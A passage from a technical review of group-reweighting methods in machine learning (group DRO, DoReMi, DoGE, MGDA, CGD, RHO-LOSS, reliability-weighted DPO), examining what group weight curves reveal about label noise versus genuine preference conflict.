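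Regularization also changed the losses that drive the weights. Under group DRO, worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds was 100% with the standard settings, 97.5% with the strong penalty and 74.2% with early stopping, all on the same photographs. Early stopping also makes the curves harder to interpret, because the group losses have not settled when training ends, as Sagawa and colleagues point out. The weights are probably still changing at that point too.

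Sagawa and colleagues' size adjustment, C/√n_g, has the opposite effect. It does not shrink as the losses fall, so it can keep the weights moving after every loss has reached zero. At C = 2, it adds about 0.23 more to the loss of a group of 56 images than to that of a group of 3,500. With the training losses at zero and a weight step size of 0.01, the ratio of the small group's weight to the large group's would grow tenfold every 1,000 updates.

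The adjustment would matter for preference data too. In the survey that Ramesh and colleagues used, China supplied fewer items than Japan, so setting C = 1 would add 0.057 to China's loss and 0.037 to Japan's. Even if the two countries had identical losses before the adjustment throughout training, 10,000 updates at the same step size would give China seven times Japan's weight.

### Weights on difficulty bins

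Panaganti and colleagues' method, Prompt-GDRO, shows several of these choices at work in a large language model. It trains the model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The groups are bins of problems, sorted by how well the model currently does on them:

1. For each problem, track how often at least one of eight attempts is correct. This rate is the problem's pass@8.
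2. Sort the problems into ten bins by pass@8, from bin 0 (below 10%) to bin 9 (90% and above). A problem changes bins only when its rate crosses a boundary by some margin, so that chance results don't move it back and forth.
3. Compute each bin's average loss in the current batch, divide it by the bin's share of the batch, and update the bin's moving-average score.
4. Multiply the score by 0.65 and exponentiate it to get the bin's weight, with a cap of 15. Scale the training signal from each problem by the weight of its bin.

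A small test on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, compared two ways of setting the weights. Without reweighting, the first-attempt success rate (pass@1) in the worst group was 33.9%. A class-based version of group DRO raised it to 37.7%, but concentrated the weight on effectively only about 12 groups. Using smoothed scores raised it to 39.6%, and about 24 groups kept substantial weight.

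The problems have correct answers, so the groups' preferences did not conflict. Reading the narrower weights as conflict would have been wrong, since a different rule spread the weight over twice as many groups. But the test can't isolate the effect of smoothing, because the better version also corrects for how often each group appears. Panaganti and colleagues call the test a toy study, and the two versions differ by only 1.9 points.

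The main experiments used models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on about 14,000 problems. Compared with ordinary Group Relative Policy Optimization, the reinforcement learning method it builds on, Prompt-GDRO raised average pass@8 across the benchmarks from 50.7% to 55.7%, from 56.3% to 63.7% and from 62.0% to 67.6%, respectively. A companion method that left the weights alone and gave some bins more attempts per problem reached similar scores of 56.1%, 62.3% and 67.8%. Better accuracy is therefore weak evidence that there was something special about the bins to which Prompt-GDRO gave more weight.

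As the models improved, the weight moved to higher-numbered bins. The paper often describes these bins as harder, but by its own definition they hold the problems that the model solves more often. The problems also moved between bins. In the largest model's run, bin 0 was almost empty by step 430 and most problems were in the top two bins, while the smallest model still had about 45% of its problems in bin 0 at step 605. A line labelled "bin 7" on the plot therefore tracks different problems at different times. Groups of annotators normally keep their members, but a team that regrouped its preference data by current loss would see weight move across the groups in the same way.

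To compare the two movements, Panaganti and colleagues subtract the average bin number of the problems from the average bin number under the weights. The difference was large and positive early on, then shrank, and for the largest model it ended slightly below zero. They interpret this as the weights moving toward a learnable frontier of problems just beyond what the model can reliably solve.

A simpler explanation is that step 3 divides each bin's loss by the bin's share of the batch. This multiplies the loss by 20 for a bin with 5% of the batch and by 2 for a bin with half of it, so if the losses are positive, rare bins tend to gain weight. The upper bins are rare while the model is weak, and the lower bins are rare once it is strong, which would produce the early positive difference and the late negative one. A run without the division would test this.

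The loss is also an odd measure of difficulty. Group Relative Policy Optimization standardizes the rewards of a problem's four training attempts so that they average zero. If all four fail, every standardized reward is zero, and the only loss left is a small penalty for drifting from the original model. Problems that the model can never solve therefore add almost nothing to their bin's score, so the hardest bin is unlikely to get a high weight.

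### Run length and model size

Pretraining studies give more direct evidence of the set-up's effect, because researchers have recomputed the weights for the same text with different models and run lengths. The groups in these studies are domains, such as web pages, books or code.

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used group DRO to choose how much of each domain to train on. They first trained a small reference model on a default mixture. They then trained a second small model, the proxy, with group weights that followed the proxy's loss minus the reference model's, an approximation to excess loss. They averaged these weights over the whole run and used the result as the mixture for a large model.

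After each update, the algorithm mixes the weights with 0.1% of a uniform distribution, which changes the curves by limiting how long an old lead can last. Suppose one of 22 domains has led the others by 0.1 for a long time, and another domain then takes a lead of 0.1 over it. At DoReMi's weight step size of 1, the new leader would catch up in weight after about 70 updates, however long the old lead had lasted.

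The algorithm also sets negative per-token differences to zero. If the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference model's on half of a domain's tokens and 0.5 lower on the rest, the average difference is zero, but the algorithm computes 0.25. A domain can therefore gain weight because each model has lower loss on different tokens, even when neither is better overall.

In Xie and colleagues' runs on the Pile, which has 22 domains, some domains started with very high weights, which fell within the first 50,000 of the 200,000 steps. After that the weights were fairly stable. The final mixture averages the weights over the whole run, so the early phase counts for more in a shorter run. For example, a domain with a weight of 0.8 for the first 10,000 steps and 0.05 afterwards averages 0.43 over 20,000 steps but only 0.09 over 200,000.

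The favoured domain also changed with the size of the proxy. With a 280-million-parameter proxy, the weight on Pile-CC, a large set of web pages, rose from a default of 0.11 to 0.61. With a 1-billion-parameter proxy it was only 0.12, and the largest weight, 0.33, went to OpenWebText2, another web collection. Xie and colleagues suggest that there may be several locally optimal mixtures. They also suspect that the group DRO optimizer works less well for larger proxies, since the 1-billion-parameter proxy did worse than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 domains.

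Both mixtures nevertheless improved an 8-billion-parameter model on every domain compared with the default, even though the one from the smaller proxy reduced the share of 13 domains. Xie and colleagues attribute this to very predictable and very random text both needing few examples, which frees training for domains that help the others. A shared model can therefore improve for every group even when the weights are very uneven.

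The reference model also affects the weights. On a second dataset with eight domains, Xie and colleagues repeated the procedure with a reference model trained on the first round's mixture. The weight on conversations rose from 0.10 to 0.22, and the weight on forums fell from 0.16 to 0.04. A third round barely changed the weights. The text was the same in all three rounds, so the change between the first two came from the reference model, whose loss the algorithm subtracts.

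*DoGE* (Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2023) reports large oscillations in the weights at individual steps when DoReMi is run on SlimPajama, a dataset with seven domains. Average weights from runs of 10,000 and 50,000 steps differed by 0.08 per domain, more than half the average weight of 0.14. The shorter run's mixture also performed worse than a uniform one. A model with 684 million parameters had an average perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.2 when trained on the shorter run's mixture, 16.5 on the uniform mixture and 16.1 on the longer run's mixture.

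Their own method, DoGE, gives a domain more weight when its gradient points in a direction that lowers the losses of all domains together. They computed weights with both methods for proxies of 60, 82 and 124 million parameters.

| Domain | DoReMi 60M | DoReMi 82M | DoReMi 124M | DoGE 60M | DoGE 82M | DoGE 124M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arxiv | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Books | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
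| C4 (web pages) | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| CommonCrawl (web pages) | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GitHub | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| StackExchange | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average difference from 82M | 0.037 | – | 0.009 | 0.015 | – | 0.005 |

DoReMi's weights depend more on the proxy model's size than DoGE's do, mainly because CommonCrawl's weight rises by 0.11 between the two smallest proxies. Neither method's weights change much between 82 and 124 million parameters. Some of DoReMi's variation could also be due to chance, since Fan and colleagues report the spread across random seeds only for DoGE, where it was at most about 0.01.

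The method affected the weights more than the size of the proxy did. At 82 million parameters, switching from DoReMi to DoGE changed a domain's weight by 0.08 on average, about as much as running DoReMi for 50,000 steps instead of 10,000. C4 had the third-highest weight under one method and the highest under the other.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the order of weight changes in a trajectory was useful. They divided a DoGE run into two, three or ten stages, averaged the weights within each, and trained a new model on the stages in order. They kept the total amount of text from each domain the same as under constant weights. Two or three stages brought no clear improvement in average perplexity, and ten stages made the model much worse. At least for training a new model, following the changes in that trajectory had no clear benefit over using its average weights.

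## Do other weighting rules mean the same thing by a high weight?

They do not. Under group DRO, a high weight means a group's loss has been high. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), another common way to balance several losses, often gives full weight to a group whose loss can hardly fall further. Other rules favour groups that help the rest, examples the model can still learn, or labels that look reliable. The same weight curve can therefore have opposite meanings under different rules.

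### The shortest combined gradient

MGDA uses the groups' gradients, not their losses. Write g_m for the gradient of group m's loss. At each step the algorithm picks the weights λ, non-negative and summing to one, that minimize the length of the combined gradient

d = λ₁g₁ + … + λ_M g_M,

and then moves the model a small step along −d. The shortest d has a useful property: g_m·d is at least ‖d‖² for every group, so a small enough step lowers every group's loss unless d is zero. When d is zero, no direction lowers all the losses to first order, and the algorithm stops. Such a point is Pareto stationary. Only groups that tie for the slowest improvement along −d can have positive weight, much as only groups that tie for the highest loss can have it at a group DRO solution.

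With two groups the weights have a formula, which Fernnado, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, use to study noise:

λ₁ = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖², clipped to between 0 and 1.

The first group gets all the weight when this ratio is at least 1, which simplifies to g₁·g₂ ≥ ‖g₁‖². Since g₁·g₂ cannot exceed ‖g₁‖‖g₂‖, the first group's gradient is then no longer than the second's.

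Suppose g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (3, 1). These gradients broadly agree, and since g₁·g₂ = 3 and ‖g₁‖² = 1, the weights are 1 and 0. If g₂ is (−3, 0) instead, the gradients point in opposite directions. The formula then gives 12/16, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the combined gradient is zero. In general, if MGDA gives all the weight to a group with a non-zero gradient, that group is not in gradient conflict with any other. Shared weight does not prove conflict, though, since two gradients at right angles also share it.

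The quadratic example shows why the short gradient often belongs to a group whose loss is already near its minimum. The losses are (x − a)² and (x + a)² + c, so the squared length of each gradient is four times the group's excess loss. With a = 1, c = 0 and the model starting at x = 2, the gradients are 2 and 6, and MGDA gives the first group full weight. The model moves to x = 1, where the first group's loss is lowest, and stops. The first group still has all the weight, although it has no excess loss and the second group has an excess loss of 4. Group DRO would have raised the second group's weight at the start and settled at x = 0 with equal weights.

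If the model starts at a point x between −1 and 1, MGDA doesn't move it, because any step that helps one group hurts the other. The first group's weight is then (1 + x)/2, which depends only on where the run began. At x = 0.5, that group has a weight of 0.75 and an excess loss of 0.25, compared with 2.25 for the other group. At a group DRO solution with shared weight, MGDA would give the same weights, since the combined gradient is zero there under both rules. But MGDA could also have stopped at many other points.

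Adding a constant to a loss doesn't change its gradient, so c has no effect on MGDA's weights. But wrong labels also change the gradient. In the earlier example with one pair of responses, both groups prefer A and one of them has 20% wrong labels. At the start, the clean group's gradient is −0.5 and the noisy group's is −0.3. MGDA gives the noisy group all the weight and stops when the model gives A a probability of 0.8. Group DRO ends with the same weights and the same model, but it gives the noisy group more weight because that group's loss is higher, while MGDA does so because its gradient is shorter.

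A flat MGDA weight curve doesn't show that the objectives agree, either. In *PSMGD*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2024) ran MGDA on a test problem with two objectives that are lowest at opposite points, and the weights stopped changing within five steps. They also found stable average weights in multi-task training with neural networks. Their own method saves time by recomputing the weights only every few steps and averaging the new ones with the old, so its weights would look steadier on a plot than the underlying MGDA weights.

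### What minibatch noise does to the weights

Training normally estimates each gradient from a minibatch. In the second example above, suppose half the minibatches give (0, 0) for g₁ and the other half give (2, 0), so the average is still (1, 0). The formula gives the first group a weight of 1 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The weight varies between minibatches even though the model is unchanged, and it averages 0.8 instead of the correct 0.75. Fernando and colleagues attribute this bias to the formula being non-linear in the gradients. In their toy problem with noisy gradients, three earlier methods failed to reach the set of best trade-offs from some starting points.

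With many parameters, noise also tends to pull the weights toward equality. In the first example, the correct weights are 1 and 0. If we add to each gradient a noise vector of squared length 10, at right angles to both gradients and to the other noise vector, the first group's weight falls to 0.68. If the second group's noise has a squared length of only 1, the first group's weight falls to 0.5. A small group with few examples in each minibatch could therefore lose weight just because its gradient estimate is noisier. Under group DRO, noise in a loss estimate makes the weights fluctuate but doesn't systematically lower the noisier group's weight.

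Larger batches reduce the problem, but they take more compute. Fernando and colleagues instead keep a moving average of each group's gradient and compute the weights from the averages. Their method, MoCo, also changes the weights in small steps and penalises unequal weights.

Chen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning*, use double sampling. The slope of MGDA's objective contains products of gradients. If a gradient is 0 or 2 with equal probability, its average is 1 but its square averages 2, so squaring a noisy estimate gives the wrong answer. Multiplying two independent estimates gives 1 on average. Their method, MoDo, draws two samples, forms gradient matrices G₁ and G₂ with one column per group, and updates

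λ ← Π(λ − γ(G₁ᵀG₂ + ρI)λ),

where Π returns the nearest valid set of weights, γ is the weight step size and ρ sets a pull toward equal weights. With γ = 0 the weights never change, and with a large γ they follow MGDA closely. The same data can therefore produce a flat line or a restless curve, depending on γ.

The analysis of MoDo finds a trade-off between fitting the training data, generalizing to new data and avoiding conflict, which means staying close to MGDA's direction. For strongly convex losses and n training examples, the bound on new-data error shrinks like 1/n^(1/2) if the weights stay nearly fixed, but only like 1/n^(1/6) if they change fast enough to follow MGDA's direction. A hundred times more data would cut the first bound tenfold and the second by about half. For non-convex losses, following that direction weakens the bound from 1/n^(1/6) to 1/n^(1/10). These are upper limits,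 so actual errors may be lower, but they give a practitioner a reason to choose a small γ, and a nearly flat curve may reflect only that choice.

*Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that, with two groups, the weights are most sensitive to small changes in the gradients when the gradients are nearly identical. One example from the family used in its proof has g₁ = (0.99, 0.0995) and g₂ = (1, 0), which gives the first group all the weight. Changing the 0.99 to 1 gives all the weight to the second group. Large swings in MGDA weights can therefore come from two groups whose gradients would produce almost the same update, because minibatch noise can move the weight from one group to the other.

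Their method switches to fixed weights whenever the two gradients are too similar. On Office-Home, a set of images from four visual domains, its accuracy was on average 1.94% lower than that of separate models for each domain, the smallest drop among the eight methods. The drop was 2.24% for MoDo and 4.63% for fixed equal weights. MGDA with exact gradients had the largest drop, 7.38%, so removing the noise from the weights was evidently not enough to produce a good model.

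The convergence theory has also improved, but this doesn't make the weights easier to interpret. *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (Chen, 2026) shows that with steadily growing batches, the squared length of the shortest combined gradient shrinks roughly like 1/T over T steps, compared with an earlier bound of 1/T^(1/4). The proof relies on the fact that this length can change no more than the gradients do, even when the direction changes much more. In the example from Huang and Chen's family, the length goes only from 0.995 to 1 while the weights flip completely. The guarantee covers a randomly chosen model from the run, not the last one, and it holds even if the weights never settle or aren't unique.

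### Groups whose gradients help the others

Common Gradient Descent (CGD), the method proposed in *Focus on the Common Good*, favours the group whose training step would most reduce the total loss of all the groups. To first order, a step on group i reduces that total in proportion to g_i·(g₁ + … + g_k). The update is

α_i ← α_i exp(η_α g_i·(g₁ + … + g_k)), then renormalize,

where α_i is the group's weight and η_α the weight step size. With g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (3, 1), the inner products are 4 and 13, so CGD raises the second group. With g₂ = (−3, 0), they are −2 and 6, and the second group rises again. MGDA gives the larger weight to the first group in both cases.

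Gradient lengths vary a lot between tasks and can make this update unstable. In practice CGD keeps each gradient's direction and replaces its length with the square root of the group's loss. The exponent becomes

η_α Σ_j √(ℓ_iℓ_j) cos(g_i, g_j).

If all the groups' gradients are at right angles, only the term with j = i remains, and it equals η_α ℓ_i, which is group DRO's update. With two groups, both exponents contain the same cross term √(ℓ₁ℓ₂) cos(g₁, g₂), which cancels when the weights are renormalized. CGD therefore updates the weights exactly as group DRO would at the same losses, whether the two groups agree completely or oppose each other.

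With three groups, the angles between the gradients start to affect the weights. If every loss is 1 and the gradients point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the sums in the exponents are 1, 2 and 1. The middle group therefore gains weight at every step, even though the gradient conflict is between the two outer groups. Group DRO would leave the weights equal in this case.

A single group that conflicts with all the others fares worse. Suppose two groups have identical gradients, the third has the opposite gradient, and all the losses are again 1. The sums are 1, 1 and −1, so the third group loses weight. It gains weight relative to the others only when its loss is more than four times theirs. Under CGD, preference conflict can therefore appear as a very low weight on the minority, and a minority weight that falls to zero does not mean the model serves that group well. This fits the method's aim,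 since its convergence theorem concerns the average loss over groups, not the worst one. DoGE uses a similar idea to weight pretraining domains.

### Examples that the model can still learn

Curriculum methods choose which examples to train on at each stage, and so in effect give every example a weight. RHO-LOSS, from Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, scores each example by

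the current model's loss − the loss of a model trained only on held-out data.

At each step, RHO-LOSS draws a large random batch and, in the paper's experiments, trains on the 10% with the highest scores. For example, a batch might include three comparisons. The model has already learned the first, which has a loss of 0.1 and a held-out loss of 0.05. The second is mislabeled, and its losses are 2.5 and 2.4. The third has losses of 1.0 and 0.2. Subtracting the held-out loss from the loss gives scores of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.8, so RHO-LOSS picks the third comparison, whereas a rule based on loss alone would pick the mislabeled one.

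Mindermann and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the images in several datasets. Selection by loss chose far more of the corrupted images than random selection did, while RHO-LOSS chose fewer than random selection. On CIFAR-10 with this noise, final accuracy was 28% with selection by loss, 85% with random selection and 91% with RHO-LOSS.

Subtracting the held-out loss resembles subtracting a group's loss floor, but the result depends on who is in the held-out data. In the earlier population, 80% of people mostly choose A and 20% mostly choose B. A held-out model trained on everyone has a loss of 1.24 on the minority. Once the current model makes the same prediction as the held-out model, the minority's average score is zero, as if its comparisons were noise. If each group had its own held-out model, the same prediction would give scores of about 0.9 for the minority and 0.08 for the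 majority.

Rarity can have a similar effect without any disagreement. Mindermann and colleagues built a dataset in which 80% of the images came from 20 of 100 classes. RHO-LOSS picked somewhat fewer images from the rare classes than random selection did, because the held-out model had seen few of them and predicted them badly. They note that the method could also favour rare groups, since models learn common groups sooner. A low score for a group could therefore mean that the model has learned its preferences, that its labels are noisy, or that the held-out model never learned them.

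### Does fluctuation mean ambiguity?

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) interprets the training history of individual examples without changing their weights. After each pass through the data, it measures the probability that the model gives to each example's recorded label. The mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. The paper calls examples with high variability "ambiguous" and those with steadily low confidence "hard to learn". Many of the hard-to-learn examples have wrong labels.

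To test the second reading, they flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences that require common sense, and retrained the model. The flipped examples moved toward low confidence. A simple classifier using only confidence separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly on a balanced test set, while one using only variability scored 70% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. They then applied the confidence classifier to SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, and relabelled a sample by hand. Of the examples it had flagged, 76% were wrong or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the rest.

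Low confidence also often went with disagreement among annotators in the part of SNLI where five people had labelled each example. Variability added little information about that disagreement once confidence was known. So even for a single example, a steadily low curve may come from a mistake or from people who sincerely differ.

Applying these readings to groups seems unsafe, because averaging over a group smooths out independent fluctuations, such as the erratic losses of mislabelled images. If the losses on single comparisons have a standard deviation of 0.3, their mean over 500 independent comparisons has a standard deviation of about 0.013. The ambiguity of single comparisons is therefore a poor explanation for a large swing in a group's loss.

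Steady low confidence is just as hard to interpret at group level. In the population with the 80 to 20 split, a model fitted to the mixture gives the minority's recorded choices an average probability of 0.31, and the majority's 0.69. The example-level rule would therefore make most of the minority's comparisons look mislabelled. The group average also hides the spread within the group. A group with many easy labels and a few that the model confidently contradicts can have the same average as a group in which every choice is uncertain. The first pattern looks more like labelling errors, and the second more like close calls.

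### Estimated reliability

Some recent methods learn a weight for each preference pair as an estimate of whether its label is right. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, model the chance of seeing the recorded label as

w p⁺ + (1 − w) p⁻,

where p⁺ is the model's probability that the true preference matches the label, p⁻ = 1 − p⁺, and w is the pair's weight. A weight of 1 means that the label is fully trusted, 1/2 makes the pair uninformative, and 0 reverses the label. Training starts from an ordinary DPO model. Every pair keeps a weight of exactly 1 unless the model contradicts its label strongly enough, so a high weight here goes with a low loss, the reverse of group DRO.

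A single label gives limited evidence of whether it is reliable. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be right or reversed and the true score margin is 2, even the best possible test is wrong 12% of the time. In their language-model experiment, they flipped 10% to 30% of about 20,000 labels. Their method lowered the weights of about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the others, so at most half of the pairs with lowered weights had been flipped.

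A judge model still preferred the resulting models' answers to those of DPO trained on clean labels 54.1% of the time, averaged over the flip rates. PLC-DPO did about as well, at 54.0%, although it applied corrections to flipped and unflipped pairs in proportion to their numbers. A reweighting method can therefore improve a model even when its weights give almost no information about which labels are wrong.

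*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) trains a small network to set the weights. The network learns from whether the model's judgement of a pair stays the same after the prompt is translated from English into Chinese and back. The paper reports the average weights for pairs with and without flipped labels.

| Task | Labels flipped | Average weight, unflipped | Average weight, flipped |
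|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Summaries | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Dialogue | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Dialogue | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The weights track reliability well for summaries with 20% noise but hardly at all for dialogue with 40% noise. They become less informative as noise grows, which is when readers would most need them.

Like other rules that treat high-loss examples as unreliable, both methods can misclassify a minority's sincere choices as errors. Luo and colleagues' weights could then fall below 1/2, which would train the model against the minority's preferences. Their guarantees require an initial model that already points in the right direction, and they warn that the initial model may not do so when label flips depend on the content of the responses. A minority's preferences would normally depend on content. Low reliability weights concentrated in one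 group are therefore a reason to ask its members again before treating their labels as errors.

The table compares the rules. Reliability weights do not have to sum to one, so the last row describes low weights throughout a group instead of a collapse.

| Rule | Signal | What a high weight means | What collapse means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Running total of losses | The group's loss has been high | One group has had the highest loss for a long time, for any reason |
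| MGDA | Current gradients | The group's loss is among the slowest to improve, often because its gradient is short | The other gradients agree with one group's short gradient, or that group's gradient is zero |
| CGD | Running total of gradient agreement, scaled by losses | Training on the group helps the others, or its own loss is high | One group lies between the others, or its loss is far above theirs |
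| RHO-LOSS | Current loss minus held-out loss | The model can still learn the example | Most of the loss that the held-out model could avoid lies in one group |
| Reliability weights | Model's agreement with the recorded label | The label looks right to the model | Low weights throughout a group: the model contradicts its labels, through error or conflict |

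## What have experiments with group weights shown?

The best evidence comes from artificial problems, where researchers choose the cause of a high loss and then plot the weights. *Focus on the Common Good* does this for group DRO in three problems. The weights collapse when one group has noisy labels and split when two groups follow different rules. This difference may help distinguish noise from conflict, but a split alone doesn't establish conflict, because the third problem produces the same split even though the groups' labels come from a single rule.

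### Three planted causes

Each problem has three groups and a linear classifier that isn't given each example's group. The inputs are two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the label is normally 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 0.

The first problem appeared in the earlier demonstration, where 20% of one group's training labels were wrong and group DRO trained only on that group. A linear classifier this small cannot memorize the errors, so the noisy group's loss stayed above the others'. The noisy group was one of the two large ones, so a shortage of data does not explain the result.

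In the second problem, each group has its own labeling rule. The first group's label depends only on whether x₁ > 0, and the dividing line turns by 30 degrees for the second group and by another 30 for the third. No labels are wrong, and a separate classifier could fit each group perfectly. But the inputs follow the same distribution in every group, so the first and third groups give opposite labels to a third of all inputs (60 degrees out of 180). This closely resembles preference conflict. Group DRO gave half the weight to each of these two groups and none to the second.

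An exact solution would have these weights. The best compromise is the middle group's own classifier, under which the outer groups tie for the highest loss. The middle group therefore has no weight, even though it disagrees with each outer group on a sixth of all inputs.

The third problem adds an input that equals the label in the first group, matches it 60% of the time in the second, and is its opposite in the third. The researchers also altered x₁ and x₂ in the first group so that they predicted only 60% of its labels. Over all the data, the extra input then predicts the label about as well as x₁ and x₂ do. Group DRO again split the weight between the first and third groups.

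| Planted cause | Group sizes | Groups with weight | Worst-group test loss, group DRO | Worst-group test loss, CGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong labels in the first group | 450, 450, 100 | First | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Rules 30 degrees apart | 499, 499, 2 | First and third | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Misleading input, reversed in the third group | 490, 490, 20 | First and third | 0.70 | 0.43 |

The losses are averages over six runs. CGD, which gives more weight to groups whose gradients help the others, put most of its weight on the middle group in the last two problems and had a lower worst-group loss in all three. Predicting 50/50 gives a loss of 0.69, so the model trained with group DRO was no better than chance on at least one group in the last two problems. The paper attributes this to the weight that group DRO gave to a very small group.

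The second problem's third group has only two training examples, which makes the result fragile. There is a 4/9 chance that neither example falls in the region where the outer groups disagree. In that case, one classifier could fit both outer groups' training labels perfectly, and the conflict would not show up in the training data.

The first two problems match the theory for a single pair of responses, in which noise in one group leads to collapse and opposed preferences lead to shared weight. But the third problem shows that shared weight is poor evidence of conflict. A similar case in preference data would be two teams that both want accurate answers, where the accurate answers are longer in one team's comparisons and shorter in the other's. A model that learned to favour longer answers would do badly on the second team, and both teams could end up with weight even though they don't disagree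 about anything.

There is a real trade-off between the outer groups in the third problem, but it comes from damaged inputs. In 40% of the first group's examples, the altered x₁ and x₂ point to the wrong label. These examples look just like the third group's but have the opposite labels, so no shared classifier can get both right. If the groups were people, asking them what they wanted would reveal no disagreement.

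### The same causes in larger models

The paper repeats the three problems with MNIST digits and a deep network, ResNet-18. The task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with groups of 4,900, 4,900 and 200 images. One version randomizes the labels of the entire first group, another rotates the images by 0, 30 or 60 degrees, and the last colours the digits so that colour predicts the label in opposite ways in the first and third groups. Worst-group test accuracy was higher under CGD than under group DRO in all three versions, at 88.8% against 85.9% with randomized labels, 85.0% against 80.6% with rotation, and 96.4% against 95.0% with colour.

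The rotated digits are a weaker test of conflict than the rotated rules. A seven turned by 60 degrees is still a seven, so a good enough network can classify all three groups correctly. Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, reports that every method reached zero training loss on the MNIST versions, and plots weights only for the small problems. Once all the losses were zero, group DRO's weights would have stopped changing, regardless of which cause had been planted.

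*Focus on the Common Good* also compares the planted problems with real datasets. It likens FMoW, satellite images labelled by land use, to the noise problem because label quality probably varies by region. Worst-region accuracy on FMoW was 30.8% under group DRO and 32.3% under ordinary training. It likens CivilComments, online comments labelled as toxic or not, to the misleading-input problem, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0% on CivilComments. These comparisons are educated guesses about how the data arose. The FMoW training groups are years rather than regions, so label noise may not differ much between them.

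### Weights when most group labels are missing

Companies often know the group of only some annotators. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) adapts group DRO to missing group labels and plots the weights on four datasets with about 10% of the labels: Waterbirds, CelebA, a coloured version of MNIST, and Adult, a dataset for predicting income. On all four, the weights started equal, then rose for the minority groups and fell for the majority groups.

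These groups also differ in how well a misleading feature predicts the label. The data contain no disagreement about what a waterbird is, so the rise in the minority's weight is another clear pattern without preference conflict.

The method can also produce this pattern by itself. At each step it assigns the unlabelled examples to groups to maximize the weighted loss, while keeping each group's share of the data close to its known share. Lokhande and colleagues point out that high-loss examples therefore go to groups with a high weight and a small share.

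Suppose two groups make up 10% and 90% of the data. In both, a tenth of the examples have a loss of 2 and the rest have a loss of 0.2, so each group's true average is 0.38. The algorithm knows the group of a random 10% of the examples and starts with equal weights. It assigns all the unlabelled high-loss examples to the small group, whose average loss then appears to be 1.84, compared with 0.22 for the large group. The small group's weight rises even though both groups have the same loss distribution, and the higher weight favours the same assignment more strongly at the next step.

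On Waterbirds, the method still reached 65% accuracy on the minority, compared with 44% for group DRO trained on just the examples with group labels, which included only five from the smallest group. With every group label available, group DRO reached 83%. But the method doesn't try to infer each example's true group, so its weight curves describe sets of examples that the algorithm has put together, which only partly match the groups named on the plot.

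### Survey answers from five countries

Ramesh and colleagues provide the main published example of group weights on real human preferences. They used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Their groups were Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and their model was Gemma-2B, a small open language model. They first trained the model for one pass over the data to give each country's most popular answer. They then paired that answer with a randomly chosen alternative for preference training, using either IPO or group-robust IPO.

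The weights rose on groups 2 and 5 and fell on the other three. Groups 2 and 5 also had the lowest accuracy before the preference stage, where accuracy is how often the model gave the winning answer a higher probability than the losing one. Ramesh and colleagues inferred that the base model performed poorly on these groups. Averaged over five seeds, the weighted version had a lower worst-group loss and a smaller gap between groups than ordinary IPO.

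Two other explanations seem unlikely. Division within a country doesn't raise its loss floor, because each label is the country's most popular answer, so a 51 to 49 split produces labels as consistent as a 95 to 5 split. If the group numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, groups 2 and 5 are Egypt and Japan, with 570 and 712 items. China had the fewest items and its weight fell, so a shortage of data would not explain the pattern either.

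The explanation based on the base model is still incomplete. IPO losses start equal however badly the model ranks a group's answers, so low initial accuracy can't raise a weight directly. It could raise one indirectly by slowing the growth of the margins, but the answers in this experiment are single letters. The margin is therefore the change in the difference between two of the model's raw scores, and its slope with respect to those scores is the same whichever letter starts ahead. Something else about the questions from groups 2 and 5 must have slowed the model's learning. The accuracy figures were also measured after the first training pass, which may itself have caused these groups' low accuracy.

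Their settings make the weights sensitive to small differences in learning. With β = 0.01, the target margin is 50 and the starting loss is 2,500. Suppose the model reaches a margin of 10 for one of two groups and 8 for the other. Its implied reward ranks both groups' answers correctly, but the losses are 1,600 and 1,764. At their weight step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 10,000 updates with this gap would give the second group 69% of the weight.

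Ramesh and colleagues also halved the weight step size whenever they lowered the model's learning rate, which happened after 4,000 iterations without improvement in the worst group's validation loss. A weight curve that levels off late in such a run may do so because the step size shrank.

### What happens when the prompt names the group

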